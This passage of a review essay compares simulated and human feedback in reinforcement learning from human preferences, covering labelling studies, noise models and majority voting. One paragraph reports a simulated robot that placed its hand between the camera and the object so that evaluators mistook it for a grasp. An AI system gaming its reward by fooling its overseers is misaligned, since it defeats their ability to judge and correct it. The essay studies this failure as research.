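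Boredom was harder to filter out. After hours in the same small arena, some contractors spent whole episodes nearly idle or moving in a straight line. The researchers checked how often each person changed direction to make sure such episodes did not make up much of the data. They describe the work as extremely monotonous, and during one round contractors reported mild motion sickness because the display lagged behind their movements. The 2019 experiments did not reveal these problems because simulated users don't get bored or motion sick.

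Rahtz and colleagues recommend good pay, unlimited breaks and many people working short sessions. Using many people should also improve the exploration data, since different people will move in different ways. But it could make the curves less consistent, because the instructions require a height of 5 to mean the same distance in every clip, and ten people are less likely to manage that than one.

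## Human and simulated answers compared on the same tasks

The two ReQueST studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of using people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes a cleaner comparison, running one algorithm on the same tasks with both kinds of oracle. A program answered the queries in some runs, and people, mostly paid contractors, answered them in others. Training with human answers usually worked as well as training with the program's answers or slightly worse, but it worked better in two tasks.

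### Choosing the better of two clips

In this method, a query is a pair of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractor picks the clip in which better things happen, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The algorithm counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards pairs the contractor can't judge. Like the basic teacher of Lee and colleagues, the simulated oracle picks the clip with the higher total true reward.

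The learned reward has to explain these choices. If it gives the two clips totals of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the oracle picks the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%, and so do totals of 103 and 101, because only the difference matters. Unlike an accept-or-reject verdict, a comparison therefore can't establish whether either clip is good enough. If the robot falls over in both clips, the contractor still picks the better one. This is useful early in training, when an oracle that could only accept or reject would reject almost everything. Christiano and colleagues also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

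A wrong comparison is neither a false acceptance nor a false rejection. The algorithm allows for wrong choices by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so however much better one clip is, the model leaves a 5% chance that the person picks the other. One wrong answer can therefore add at most about 3 to the fitting loss (−log 0.05). Without this allowance, a wrong answer about clips 10 points apart would add about 10. GEM has no such protection against a single bad verdict.

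Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) note in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* that their simulated labels take a more informative form than realistic human labels, are more numerous, and contain no noise. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, people and a program answered the same kind of question, and one set of synthetic runs used the same number of answers as the human runs. Of the three differences, only noise should remain between those two sets of runs, but the results point to other differences as well.

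### Seven hundred answers about simulated robots

The eight robot tasks included making a one-legged robot hop to the right and balancing a pendulum. People answered 700 queries per task, and the program answered 350, 700 or 1,400. Agents trained with 700 of the program's answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Those trained with 1,400 slightly outperformed them, perhaps because the learned reward gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which researchers call reward shaping.

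Human answers were at best as efficient as synthetic ones and at worst half as efficient, in which case 700 human answers were about as useful as 350 synthetic ones. This loss is modest because a contractor needed only three to five seconds per query and could answer 700 in about an hour.

The results for individual tasks are less reliable. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of five, and training on a learned reward varied more from run to run than ordinary training. If people and the program were equally good, a single human run would beat the program's average about half the time. An author also supplied the answers on two tasks because time was short. On a third, a contractor did not follow the usual labelling schedule, which made progress irregular.

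The researchers removed the penalty for large torques from the true rewards because nobody can see torque in a video. The program would have had information that the contractors lacked if the penalty had stayed. Removing it made the comparison fairer but also restricted the comparison to goals that people can judge by eye.

### Why people did better on the Ant task

In the Ant task, a four-legged robot is supposed to run to the right. Training on human answers clearly worked better than training on synthetic ones, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to their instructions. They told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for training.

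The program added the bonus for staying upright to the speed, so speed could outweigh posture. Suppose the true reward gives 1 point for staying upright during a clip and 1 point per metre travelled. In one clip the robot stays upright and moves half a metre, for 1.5 points. In the other it slides 2 metres on its back, for 2 points. The program picks the slide, while a contractor who follows the instructions picks the upright robot.

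The contractor's answer is wrong by the true reward. Yet the agent trained on such answers earned more of that reward, presumably because a robot that can stand is better placed to learn to run. The contractors judged each clip by a standard other than the true reward, and that standard worked better for teaching the original goal. The same instructions would have hindered the agent if Ant's fastest way to move had been on its back.

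This is weak evidence that people make better oracles, because the useful standard came from the researchers' instructions. A program could have applied the same rule by checking the robot's posture first and comparing speeds only to break ties. Christiano and colleagues report no such run, but if it had matched the contractors, the improvement would be due to the rule rather than to human judgment.

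### Seven Atari games

Contractors answered 5,500 queries for each of seven Atari games, after being told to play the game for five minutes. Human answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. The paper gives the number of synthetic answers as 350, 700 or 1,400, but this looks like an error carried over from the robot tasks, since the same passage discusses results with 3,300. As in the robot tasks, each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results here are averages of three runs.

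Christiano and colleagues suggest three causes for the gap. Contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run differently, and they worked at an uneven pace, so that many answers could be about whatever the agent was doing at the time. The uneven pace is unrelated to how well people judge.

Badly timed answers can harm training even when they are all correct. In another experiment, the program gave all its answers at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies. Better scheduling might therefore reduce the loss from using people.

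The contractors did worst on Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing, which wouldn't affect a program that reads the score.

On Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars, people's answers trained a better agent than the program's answers did. An agent that drives at random seldom overtakes anyone, so in many pairs neither clip scores any points and the program marks them as ties. Contractors tended to favour the clip in which the car made some progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their answers beat one that learned from the true score with a similar algorithm, although it only matched DQN, another standard algorithm.

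Enduro is better evidence than Ant for the value of human judgement. Contractors had instructions to prefer overtaking and to avoid being overtaken, but they also recognised getting closer to the next car as progress, which the instructions didn't mention. A program could measure that distance too, but somebody would have to think of it first.

### A hand between the camera and the object

People are sometimes fooled when a program would not be. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied this work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

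The evaluators mistook the pose for a grasp, so the learned reward scored it highly and training reinforced it. This is reward exploitation, even though the learned reward may have predicted the evaluators' answers accurately.

The mistake is possible because a camera image loses depth. If the camera is at the origin and looks along the z axis, a point at (x, y, z) appears in the image at (x/z, y/z). A hand at (0.1, 0.1, 1) and an object at (0.2, 0.2, 2) both appear at (0.1, 0.1), even though they are about one metre apart. A program that reads the positions from the simulator calculates this distance without using the image and rejects the grasp.

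If such a program checks only distance, it will accept a hand that touches the object without holding it. On a real robot, it may have no exact positions to read. It would then have to work from camera images and could be fooled in the same way as a person.

Assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time does not help here, because everyone who watches from the same angle is likely to make the same mistake about the hand. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. The post shows that this failure can happen, but it gives no count of how many people were fooled or how often.

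The same post describes a task where human answers had an advantage over a written reward. In less than an hour, one evaluator taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by giving about 900 answers. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and they judged the resulting flip much less elegant. However, they had also supplied the human answers themselves.

### An oracle that recognises only one way to win

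Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found a task in which a program with supposedly perfect knowledge did worse than people. Their agent played Pac-Man on a small grid with two pieces of food and one ghost. It received the game's own reward throughout, and advice about its actions served only to speed up its learning. Ten volunteers each trained the agent five times, and a run usually took 60 to 90 minutes.

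The researchers built the simulated oracle by training an agent to play the game optimally. The oracle recommended that agent's best action in each state and treated every other action as bad. But many games can be won in more than one way. For example, the oracle seldom recommended moving towards the ghost, while people sometimes recommended it to reach the food sooner.

Such advice can greatly distort the reward. Suppose going up and going left lead to equally quick wins, but the oracle's own policy goes up. With the settings Yu and colleagues used in their Pac-Man simulations, one way of applying the advice adds 10 points to the reward for going up and subtracts 10 from the reward for going left. The rewards for two equally good moves then differ by 20 points, in a game where each step loses only 1 point.

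Yu and colleagues conclude that people did better because they could approve of several good strategies. This is plausible, but their system also counted each recommendation against every other action at that moment. People could therefore show flexibility only by recommending different actions at different times, perhaps by going along with whatever the agent was already trying.

Some of the volunteers' advantage may also have come from giving advice when the agent most needed it. The researchers roughly matched the amount of advice by showing volunteers how often they had intervened and aiming for about 1% of steps, mostly early in training. The program gave its advice during an initial share of the episodes, which at the same 1% setting would be the first 300 of 30,000. The volunteers could choose when to give advice, and the interface could repeat their last piece of advice over several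 steps.

The fault lay in how the researchers had written this oracle, which contained a perfect strategy but was poor at evaluating others. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' program accepts any action whose value is close enough to the best, so it would have accepted both winning moves.

### Advice at random moments, and frustration

A program can also give correct advice at unhelpful times. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018), an agent had to rescue an injured person from a maze-like game level while avoiding radiation. When told "right", the agent kept going right for a set number of steps and remembered the advice for every square it crossed. When that number was five, the words "down" and "right" were enough for the agent to take the shortest route every time.

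Krening then tested an oracle that had correct advice for every square but offered it at only 20% of steps, chosen at random. The agent that followed each piece of advice for five steps started well but ended up worse than one that followed it for a single step. The five-step agent sometimes reached a square next to a wall while still following earlier advice, remembered that advice for the new square and kept walking into the wall, often for many episodes before the oracle happened to correct it.

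A person who saw this would probably correct the agent quickly. Krening points out that someone who trusted the simulation might have discarded the five-step setting, even though it suited the way people give advice. This is a reasonable prediction, but the study didn't compare the two settings with human teachers.

Krening also had 24 people without machine learning expertise train two agents each, in random order. One agent followed spoken directions, and the other learned from praise and criticism. Participants found the agent that followed directions less frustrating and more intelligent, and said they could see more clearly how it used their input. They gave both agents about the same amount of input.

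A simulated oracle would not have shown this difference, since a program doesn't get frustrated or confused. Participants could stop training whenever they wanted, so frustration could affect how many answers an algorithm receives. Frustration might also make people less careful, but the study did not measure whether frustrated participants gave worse advice.

### One human adviser at five levels of uncertainty

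Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, compared a program and a person as advisers to a learning agent. The agent had 10,000 attempts to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 144 squares, without falling into a hole, and earned 1 point each time it reached the goal. Before training, an adviser rated some of the squares from −2 to +2. The researchers used the lake to test a method intended for planning long sequences of edits to software models.

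They assigned each set of advice an uncertainty u, which determined how strongly it changed the agent's initial behaviour. Suppose the agent initially takes each of four moves with 25% probability. One move leads into a hole rated −2, and the other three lead to unrated squares. Under the published formulas, the probability of moving into the hole falls to 0 if u is 0, to about 8% if u is 0.2, and only to about 22% if u is 0.8.

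The table shows the average number of points. An agent without advice earned 698.

| Uncertainty | Program, all squares | Program, 20% of squares | Person, 10% of squares | Person, 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

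The amount of advice differs in every column, so the table doesn't compare a person and a program given equal advice. Still, at an uncertainty of 0.4 or more, the person who rated about 14 squares did better on average than the program that rated about 29. The program rated the holes and the goal, whereas a person can choose more useful squares, such as those every safe route has to cross.

The adviser was one of the authors and had full information about the map. The researchers also set the uncertainty themselves, so it didn't reflect real doubt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people advise when they are unsure. It mostly compares two ways of choosing squares, and a program that picked the squares on every safe route might have done as well as the author.

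### Crowd workers and recent comparisons

Larger comparisons have given mixed results. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, had about 100 crowd workers with no experience of reinforcement learning compare pairs of clips. It trained some agents on these labels and others on labels from a script that used the true reward. The table shows average scores on five Atari games, with the standard deviation over three runs.

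| Game | Script | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

The crowd workers did better on all five games, but three of the differences are tiny compared with the variation between runs. The advantage is clear in Breakout and likely in Qbert. Qbert was the game in which human answers failed in 2017, so that failure doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of using people.

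In the simulated robot tasks, the effect of using human labels depended on the rest of the system. With one learning algorithm and a simple reward network, crowd labels lowered the average score for walking, hopping and running from 74.8 to 51.9. With the same algorithm and a transformer reward network, they raised it from 63.3 to 71.8. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also found that the effect varied by method. One method did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while two others gave similar results with both.

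*Uni-RLHF* also gave its crowd workers five worked examples and discarded labels from those who disagreed too often with expert answers. In a test on a driving task, these steps brought agreement with the experts to 98%. The scores therefore apply to screened workers, and unscreened ones would probably do worse.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used ratings instead of comparisons. Eight participants gave 100 ratings each in one or both of two simulated robot tasks, and the researchers trained separate rewards for each person. The simulated ratings came from dividing the true total reward into ranges. People used from 4 to 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true reward. Agents trained on human ratings still did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones.

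The small gap is encouraging because the method's theory assumes ratings without noise. But the researchers measured success by the true reward, so the gap shows only that the ratings contained most of the information about that reward. It doesn't show that the agents moved the way participants wanted.

Pooling answers from many people may be harder. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested methods that choose which pairs of clips to ask about. With synthetic labels, its own method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. With crowd labels, no method predicted people's choices well, and none did better choosing its queries than picking them at random. The researchers suspect that the crowd's labels reflected several conflicting standards.

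Ordinary mistakes could also explain some of the poor predictions, because no reward can predict random errors. The failure of query selection is more worrying for methods such as GEM and RAQ, which depend on asking informative questions. The pairs that are most informative in theory may be borderline cases that people find hard to judge. But selection doesn't always help, even with perfect answers. In experiments where a program supplied every answer, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing the pairs on which their networks disagreed most made some tasks harder to learn.

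## Programs that imitate human error, and how well they match people

Most of the simulated oracles so far gave perfect answers, which people don't. Researchers can test whether an algorithm tolerates errors, without hiring anyone, by using a program that has access to the true reward but is designed to give some wrong answers. This test is useful only if the program's errors roughly match people's. The few direct comparisons suggest that people depart from the written reward in ways that random errors don't capture.

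### Why researchers simulate imperfect people

One reason to use programs instead of people is that an experiment can need so many answers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, in ten simulated environments. Each kind required five datasets of 10,000 items per environment, or 500,000 items in total. At four seconds per item, about the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a person would have needed more than 550 hours for each kind.

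Programs also make experiments repeatable, because another laboratory can run the same code with the same settings. An experimenter can change one kind of error while holding everything else fixed, whereas a human contractor can't be careless exactly 10% of the time and perfect otherwise. Because the program answers from a known reward, the experimenter can also measure how much harm each kind of error does.

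This convenience may have made researchers too reluctant to test with people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of preference-learning research from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

### B-Pref's five departures from perfection

The basic teacher in B-Pref, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, always picks the clip with the larger total reward. To make the choice noisy, they use

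P(A) = exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ(A)) / [exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ(A)) + exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ(B))]

where P(A) is the probability of picking clip A, rₜ is the true reward at step t, and H is the number of steps in a clip. The constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the teacher becomes perfect. The constant γ controls memory. At γ = 1 every step counts equally, while a lower value gives more weight to the end of the clip.

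The teacher's three remaining settings make it reverse its answer with probability ε, skip the question if both clips earn less than a threshold, and declare a tie if the clips' summed rewards differ by less than a threshold. Both thresholds equal 10% of what the agent currently earns on average over the length of a clip.

Suppose each clip lasts four steps. In clip A the robot earns 4 points in the first step and nothing afterwards. In clip B it earns 3 points, all in the last step. The agent currently averages 20 points over four steps, so both thresholds are 2. The perfect teacher picks A.

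| Departure | Setting | Answer about this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | β = 1 | A with 73% probability, B with 27% |
| Short memory | γ = 0.9 | B, because A's 4 points shrink to 2.92 |
| Mistakes | ε = 0.1 | A with 90% probability, B with 10% |
| Skipped questions | Threshold of 2 | A, because at least one clip earns more than 2 |
| Ties | Threshold of 2 | Tie, because the sums differ by only 1 |

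The thresholds rise as the agent improves. If the agent averaged only 5 points, the threshold would be 0.5 and the teacher that allows ties would pick A. If it averaged more than 40, the teacher that skips questions would discard the pair because both clips would score too low by the new standard. People's standards may well shift in a similar way. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* makes its rating scale adjustable during training for this reason, citing research on how people's internal standards change over time.

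The random-choice teacher errs mostly on pairs with similar rewards, while the mistake-prone teacher errs equally often on all pairs. If A were better by 10 points, the random-choice teacher would pick B about once in 22,000 questions, and the mistake-prone teacher once in ten. If A were better by only 0.1 points, the random-choice teacher would pick B 48% of the time, and the mistake-prone teacher still 10%. The random-choice teacher resembles a person who finds two clips hard to tell apart, and the mistake-prone teacher resembles a person who presses the wrong key. Metz and colleagues chose noise that resembles random choice. They perturb the underlying reward before comparing clips, so most wrong answers concern pairs with similar rewards. They also leave out pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, which removes some of the questions that people would find hardest.

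The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because β multiplies them. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the same teacher with β = 1 would almost never pick B. B-Pref's tasks have different reward scales, so the same β represents a careful person in one task and a careless one in another.

### What the errors did to learning

Lee and colleagues tested one departure at a time. They trained agents with two learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, two walking and two robot-arm, and ran each combination ten times. They divided each agent's score by the score of an agent trained on the true reward. The results appear in charts, without a table of losses.

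Wrong answers did the most obvious damage. Both algorithms often performed poorly with the random-choice and mistake-prone teachers. The result for the random-choice teacher is a little surprising, because the algorithms fit their rewards with the same formula that generated its errors. Evidently, a correct model of the noise does not make up for the information lost to it, at least when the number of questions is limited.

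Skips and ties were much less harmful. On four-legged walking, the hardest of the walking tasks, they even led to better agents than perfect answers did. A likely explanation is that the perfect teacher always picks a winner, which trains the learned reward to score two clips differently even when they are practically equal, while a tie trains it to score them alike. Letting people decline to choose could therefore improve the data, provided they decline on pairs that are practically equal.

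Lee and colleagues do not discuss how much short memory hurt. In the walking tasks a clip has 50 steps, and at γ = 0.9 the last seven steps carry more than half the weight. This weighting probably matters little when a robot walks steadily, since the end of the clip looks like the rest, but it could matter a lot when an early event decides whether the task succeeds.

They also tried the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues had used. It helped only marginally with the mistake-prone teacher on the two-legged walking task. The allowance protects against wrong answers but also weakens correct ones.

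The results on choosing questions were more encouraging with simulated teachers than with crowd workers, for whom no selection method beat picking pairs at random. On the four-legged task, asking about the pairs with the most uncertain reward predictions produced better agents than random selection, even though the teacher that allows ties marked more of those pairs as ties. That teacher detects a tie by subtracting two known numbers, whereas a person shown the same pair may guess, and the algorithm would then learn from the guess.

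### Strict and lenient oracles

Another way to make an oracle less than perfect is to change its standard. The oracle of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which accepts any action close enough in value to the best one, becomes stricter or more lenient as its cut-off δ changes:

A(s, a) = 0 if Q(s, a) ≥ max Q(s, ·) − δ, and A(s, a) = 1 otherwise

Here 0 means acceptable, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards.

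Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a car trained in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it keeps driving when an ambulance approaches. Suppose its four options have the values below.

| Action | Value | δ = 0 | δ = 3 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 10 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Slow down | 8 | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Change lanes | 5 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
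| Keep driving | −20 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

All three oracles classify continuing to drive as unacceptable, which is the error that matters most. They differ on the options in between, though each applies its own standard correctly. The method learns to predict "blind spots", states in which the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent, so that it can ask for help there. A stricter oracle therefore makes the agent more cautious. With δ = 0, a car that only slows down has a blind spot and asks for help it may not need.

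An oracle that only demonstrates the best action can be even stricter. If the agent treats any difference from the demonstration as a possible error, it will flag its own action even when the demonstrated one is no better. The Pac-Man oracle of Yu and colleagues had the same flaw. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore treat such differences as noisy evidence and estimate statistically how often they indicate a real error.

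A cut-off seems closer to some human behaviour than random mistakes do. The telephone users in the Cambridge dialogue experiments appeared to report a failure only when something had gone seriously wrong, much as an oracle with a large δ consistently accepts moderate faults.

### Adding human error to yes-or-no answers

B-Pref's errors apply to comparisons, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts them to scripted users who label a single clip good or bad. Each user gives the clip a score S between 0 and 1, which is a weighted average of three features such as posture, direction and speed. The user calls the clip good if S is above 0.5. To add noise, the researchers pick one of the five errors at random for every label, and they use two sets of settings.

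| Error | How it changes a label | Milder noise | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | "Good" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S − 0.5))) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| Short memory | Each step counts for a fixed fraction of the next one | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistakes | Reverses the label with a fixed probability | 10% | 20% |
| Skipped questions | Drops the label at random | 10% | 25% |
| Ties | Replaces the label with 0.5 if S is close to 0.5 | Within 0.1 | Within 0.2 |

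A perfect user calls a clip with a score of 0.65 good. Under the milder settings, the simulated user mistakenly calls it bad 10% of the time, and the tie rule doesn't change the label because 0.65 is more than 0.1 from the boundary. Under the stronger settings, the tie rule replaces the label with 0.5. If the robot stumbles at the end of the clip and the late steps lower the score to 0.45, a user with a short memory calls the clip bad.

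The milder noise changes 16% of labels and the stronger noise 28%. The random-choice error is far more severe than its setting of β = 1 suggests. Because S cannot exceed 1, S − 0.5 is at most 0.5, so even a flawless clip gets the label "good" only 62% of the time. The clip at 0.65 gets it 54% of the time. B-Pref also uses β = 1, but multiplies it by a sum of rewards over many steps, which can be much larger than S − 0.5. The random-choice error applies to one label in five, so near-random answers account for about 8 to 10 of the 16 percentage points under the milder noise. The milder setting therefore describes users who mostly answer well but sometimes answer almost at random.

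These users also skip questions at random, whereas B-Pref's teacher skips a question when both clips are poor. Random skipping reduces the amount of data without giving the algorithm any information.

The paper tests a method that sorts 30 users into a few groups with similar tastes and learns one reward per group, using only 50 or 100 labels from each user. The method still largely outperformed the alternatives at both noise levels, which is good evidence that it tolerates independent errors. Pooling users helps with this kind of error because their random mistakes tend to cancel out.

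However, the settings do not reproduce the most striking pattern in the Cambridge data, where users were far more likely to accept an incomplete task than to reject a completed one. None of the five errors is designed to produce this bias, and pooling labels would not remove it if every user in the group shared it. The researchers leave tests with real people to future work.

### Eight people with eight rating scales

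The rating study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* shows one way people differ from a scripted rater. Its eight participants often gave different ratings to clips with nearly equal total rewards. The script does this only if a boundary between two ratings falls between the totals.

The researchers take this as a sign that people have preferences the written reward leaves out. That is plausible, but carelessness would produce the same pattern. Showing people the same clip twice could help distinguish the two, because random errors are less likely to repeat than ratings based on a different standard. Fatigue seems an unlikely cause because participants rated their overall workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

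People also used the scale differently from the script. They chose their own number of levels, and some used a level for just one clip, whereas the simulated dataset had equal numbers of clips at every level. A program that imitated these participants would need a separate scale for each person as well as some noise. But agents did about equally well with either kind of rating, so an unrealistic rater can still give a fair estimate of final performance.

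### Do people add up the reward?

A more basic assumption is that people compare clips by the total reward within each one, which is the starting point for all of B-Pref's teachers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple delivery game. A vehicle moves across a grid, losing 1 point per move and gaining 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rewards by playing, and the researchers excluded anyone who had not understood them. The remaining participants then compared pairs of short paths.

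The alternative to the total is regret, the number of points a path gives up compared with the best possible play:

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most that a perfect player could still earn from a position. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination, so that V(start) is 45. On one path it makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a total of −1. It ends eight moves away, where V is 42, so its regret is 45 − 41 = 4. On the other path it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. It ends two moves away, where V is 48, and its regret is 0. A teacher that adds up rewards picks the detour for coins. A teacher that minimises regret picks the direct route.

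Forty-two participants saw only the paths. Two other groups, of 39 and 43 people, also saw each path's total or its regret. The table shows how often a perfect teacher following each rule would have agreed with the participants.

| | Higher total | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw only the paths | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Participants who saw the number in question | 75.3% | 75.8% |

Without help, people agreed with the standard scripted teacher less than half the time, even though they knew the rewards. Guessing might have scored somewhat below 50%, because the dataset format allows ties. Agreement also depends on which pairs the researchers chose, and it would have been higher for pairs in which both rules favour the same path. Still, this is a very poor match for a rule that most simulated teachers follow.

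Displaying the numbers helped considerably, although the researchers did not tell anyone to use them. About a quarter of the answers still went against the number on the screen. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* did the same when they preferred clips with lower displayed totals.

The low agreement does not mean that people answered carelessly. If a program matched the rule only half the time because of random reversals, its answers would contain almost no useful information, however many it gave. Yet when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned rewards by assuming that people compare totals, the answers of people who had seen only the paths caught up with those of people who had seen the totals. With the largest training sets, both led to near-optimal behaviour equally often. The answers of people who had seen only the paths therefore contained useful information that an agreement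 rate does not measure. Many of these people probably considered where a path left the vehicle, much as contractors playing Enduro gave credit for getting closer to the next car.

Other agreement rates are higher but measure different things. The Cambridge users matched their scripted check more often, but they judged whether a task was complete instead of comparing two clips. The 98% agreement in *Uni-RLHF* was with experts, so it shows that people can learn to match other people.

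### Teaching people to follow the rule

In real applications, nobody has written down the true reward, so it cannot be shown to participants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried two interventions that do not need it when people give their answers. In one, they taught participants to calculate either the total or the regret and had them practise with feedback. Each group had 10 people, who judged 50 pairs. Both groups' judgments moved significantly closer to the rule they had learned.

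The lesson about totals also carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards, but the lesson about regret did not. Participants who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate in the new game and rated their ability to apply the rule at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for those who had learned to use the total. But they agreed with their rule more, rating their agreement at 6.6 compared with 4.8. People apparently find regret a more sensible standard but cannot easily compute it.

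The simpler intervention changed only the question. In groups of nine, some participants saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly towards the total, but the one about decision-making had no significant effect on agreement with regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question written to promote a third rule moved people significantly towards regret instead, so the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

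Closer agreement usually led to better learned rewards, except when people were trained to compare totals in the delivery game. They followed that rule much more closely than the control group, but the rewards learned from their answers were comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what comparisons of totals can reveal about a reward. People who imitate a simulated teacher more closely can therefore become less useful if that teacher follows a poor rule.

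### When asking more people helps

How much a majority vote helps depends on the kind of error. If each judge is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that a majority of three is wrong is

3e²(1 − e) + e³

For five judges, the probability is

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

The table applies these formulas to clips A and B from the B-Pref example, where A is the correct answer. The last row uses the rate at which Cambridge users accepted incomplete tasks.

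| Judges | One wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake-prone teachers | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Random-choice teachers | 27% | 18% | 12% |
| Teachers with short memory | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cambridge users, incomplete tasks | 57% | 60% | 63% |

Voting corrects occasional slips well, but it corrects errors on close calls more slowly. It does not correct for short memory, because every teacher discounts the start of clip A in the same way. It makes the Cambridge users' answers slightly less accurate, because when the typical judge is wrong more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

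The same problem can occur even when the average error rate is acceptable. Suppose judges are wrong on about 10% of states overall. In a tenth of the states, an awkward camera angle fools each judge 80% of the time, and in the rest each judge is wrong about 2% of the time. A majority of three is then wrong about 9.1% of the time and a majority of five about 9.4%, so adding judges barely reduces the error rate. If the same 10% were spread evenly over all states, a majority of three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

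Shared errors are also harder to notice. If three judges each err independently 10% of the time, their unanimous verdicts are wrong about once in 730 cases. If instead everyone misjudges the same tenth of the states and judges the rest correctly, the judges always agree and are wrong one time in ten. An experimenter who estimated reliability by repeating questions would conclude that these judges never make mistakes.

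A learned reward averages over answers even without a formal vote. When A is better than B and a teacher reverses 10% of its answers about them, fitting the standard formula for comparisons gives a reward difference of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in favour of A. At 20% the difference shrinks to about 1.4, but A still has the higher reward, and more answers make the estimate more precise. The noise term in the Cambridge group's Gaussian process depends on the same averaging. With the short-memory teacher, every additional answer favours B and pushes the reward further in the wrong direction.

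This makes independent random errors a fairly lenient test of an algorithm. Passing it shows that the algorithm can handle occasional slips, but gives little reason to expect that it can handle a camera angle that misleads everyone. Asking the same question again will not remove a consistent departure from the written reward. Such a departure is not always harmful, however, as when contractors in the Ant task put posture before speed.

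Majority voting can discard the right answer when the judges see different situations. In the problem that Ramakrishnan and colleagues study, many real situations look identical to the agent. Suppose one in 50 of them contains an ambulance, and 20 people each judge a different situation correctly. About two times in three, all 20 will call the agent's driving acceptable. If one of them sees the ambulance and objects, that judge is outvoted 19 to 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead mark the state as a blind spot after a single direct "unacceptable" verdict, and they don't treat any number of "acceptable" verdicts as proof that it is safe.

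## Many untrained judges who guide exploration but do not set the reward

In most of the experiments so far, people's answers shaped the reward the agent learned to maximise, so a mistake that every judge makes becomes part of what the agent tries to achieve. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) keeps people's answers out of the agent's objective. In its method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), people judge which of two states is closer to the goal. HuGE uses these answers only to choose where the agent explores next, and the agent learns how to act from the states it reaches.

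### One round of HuGE

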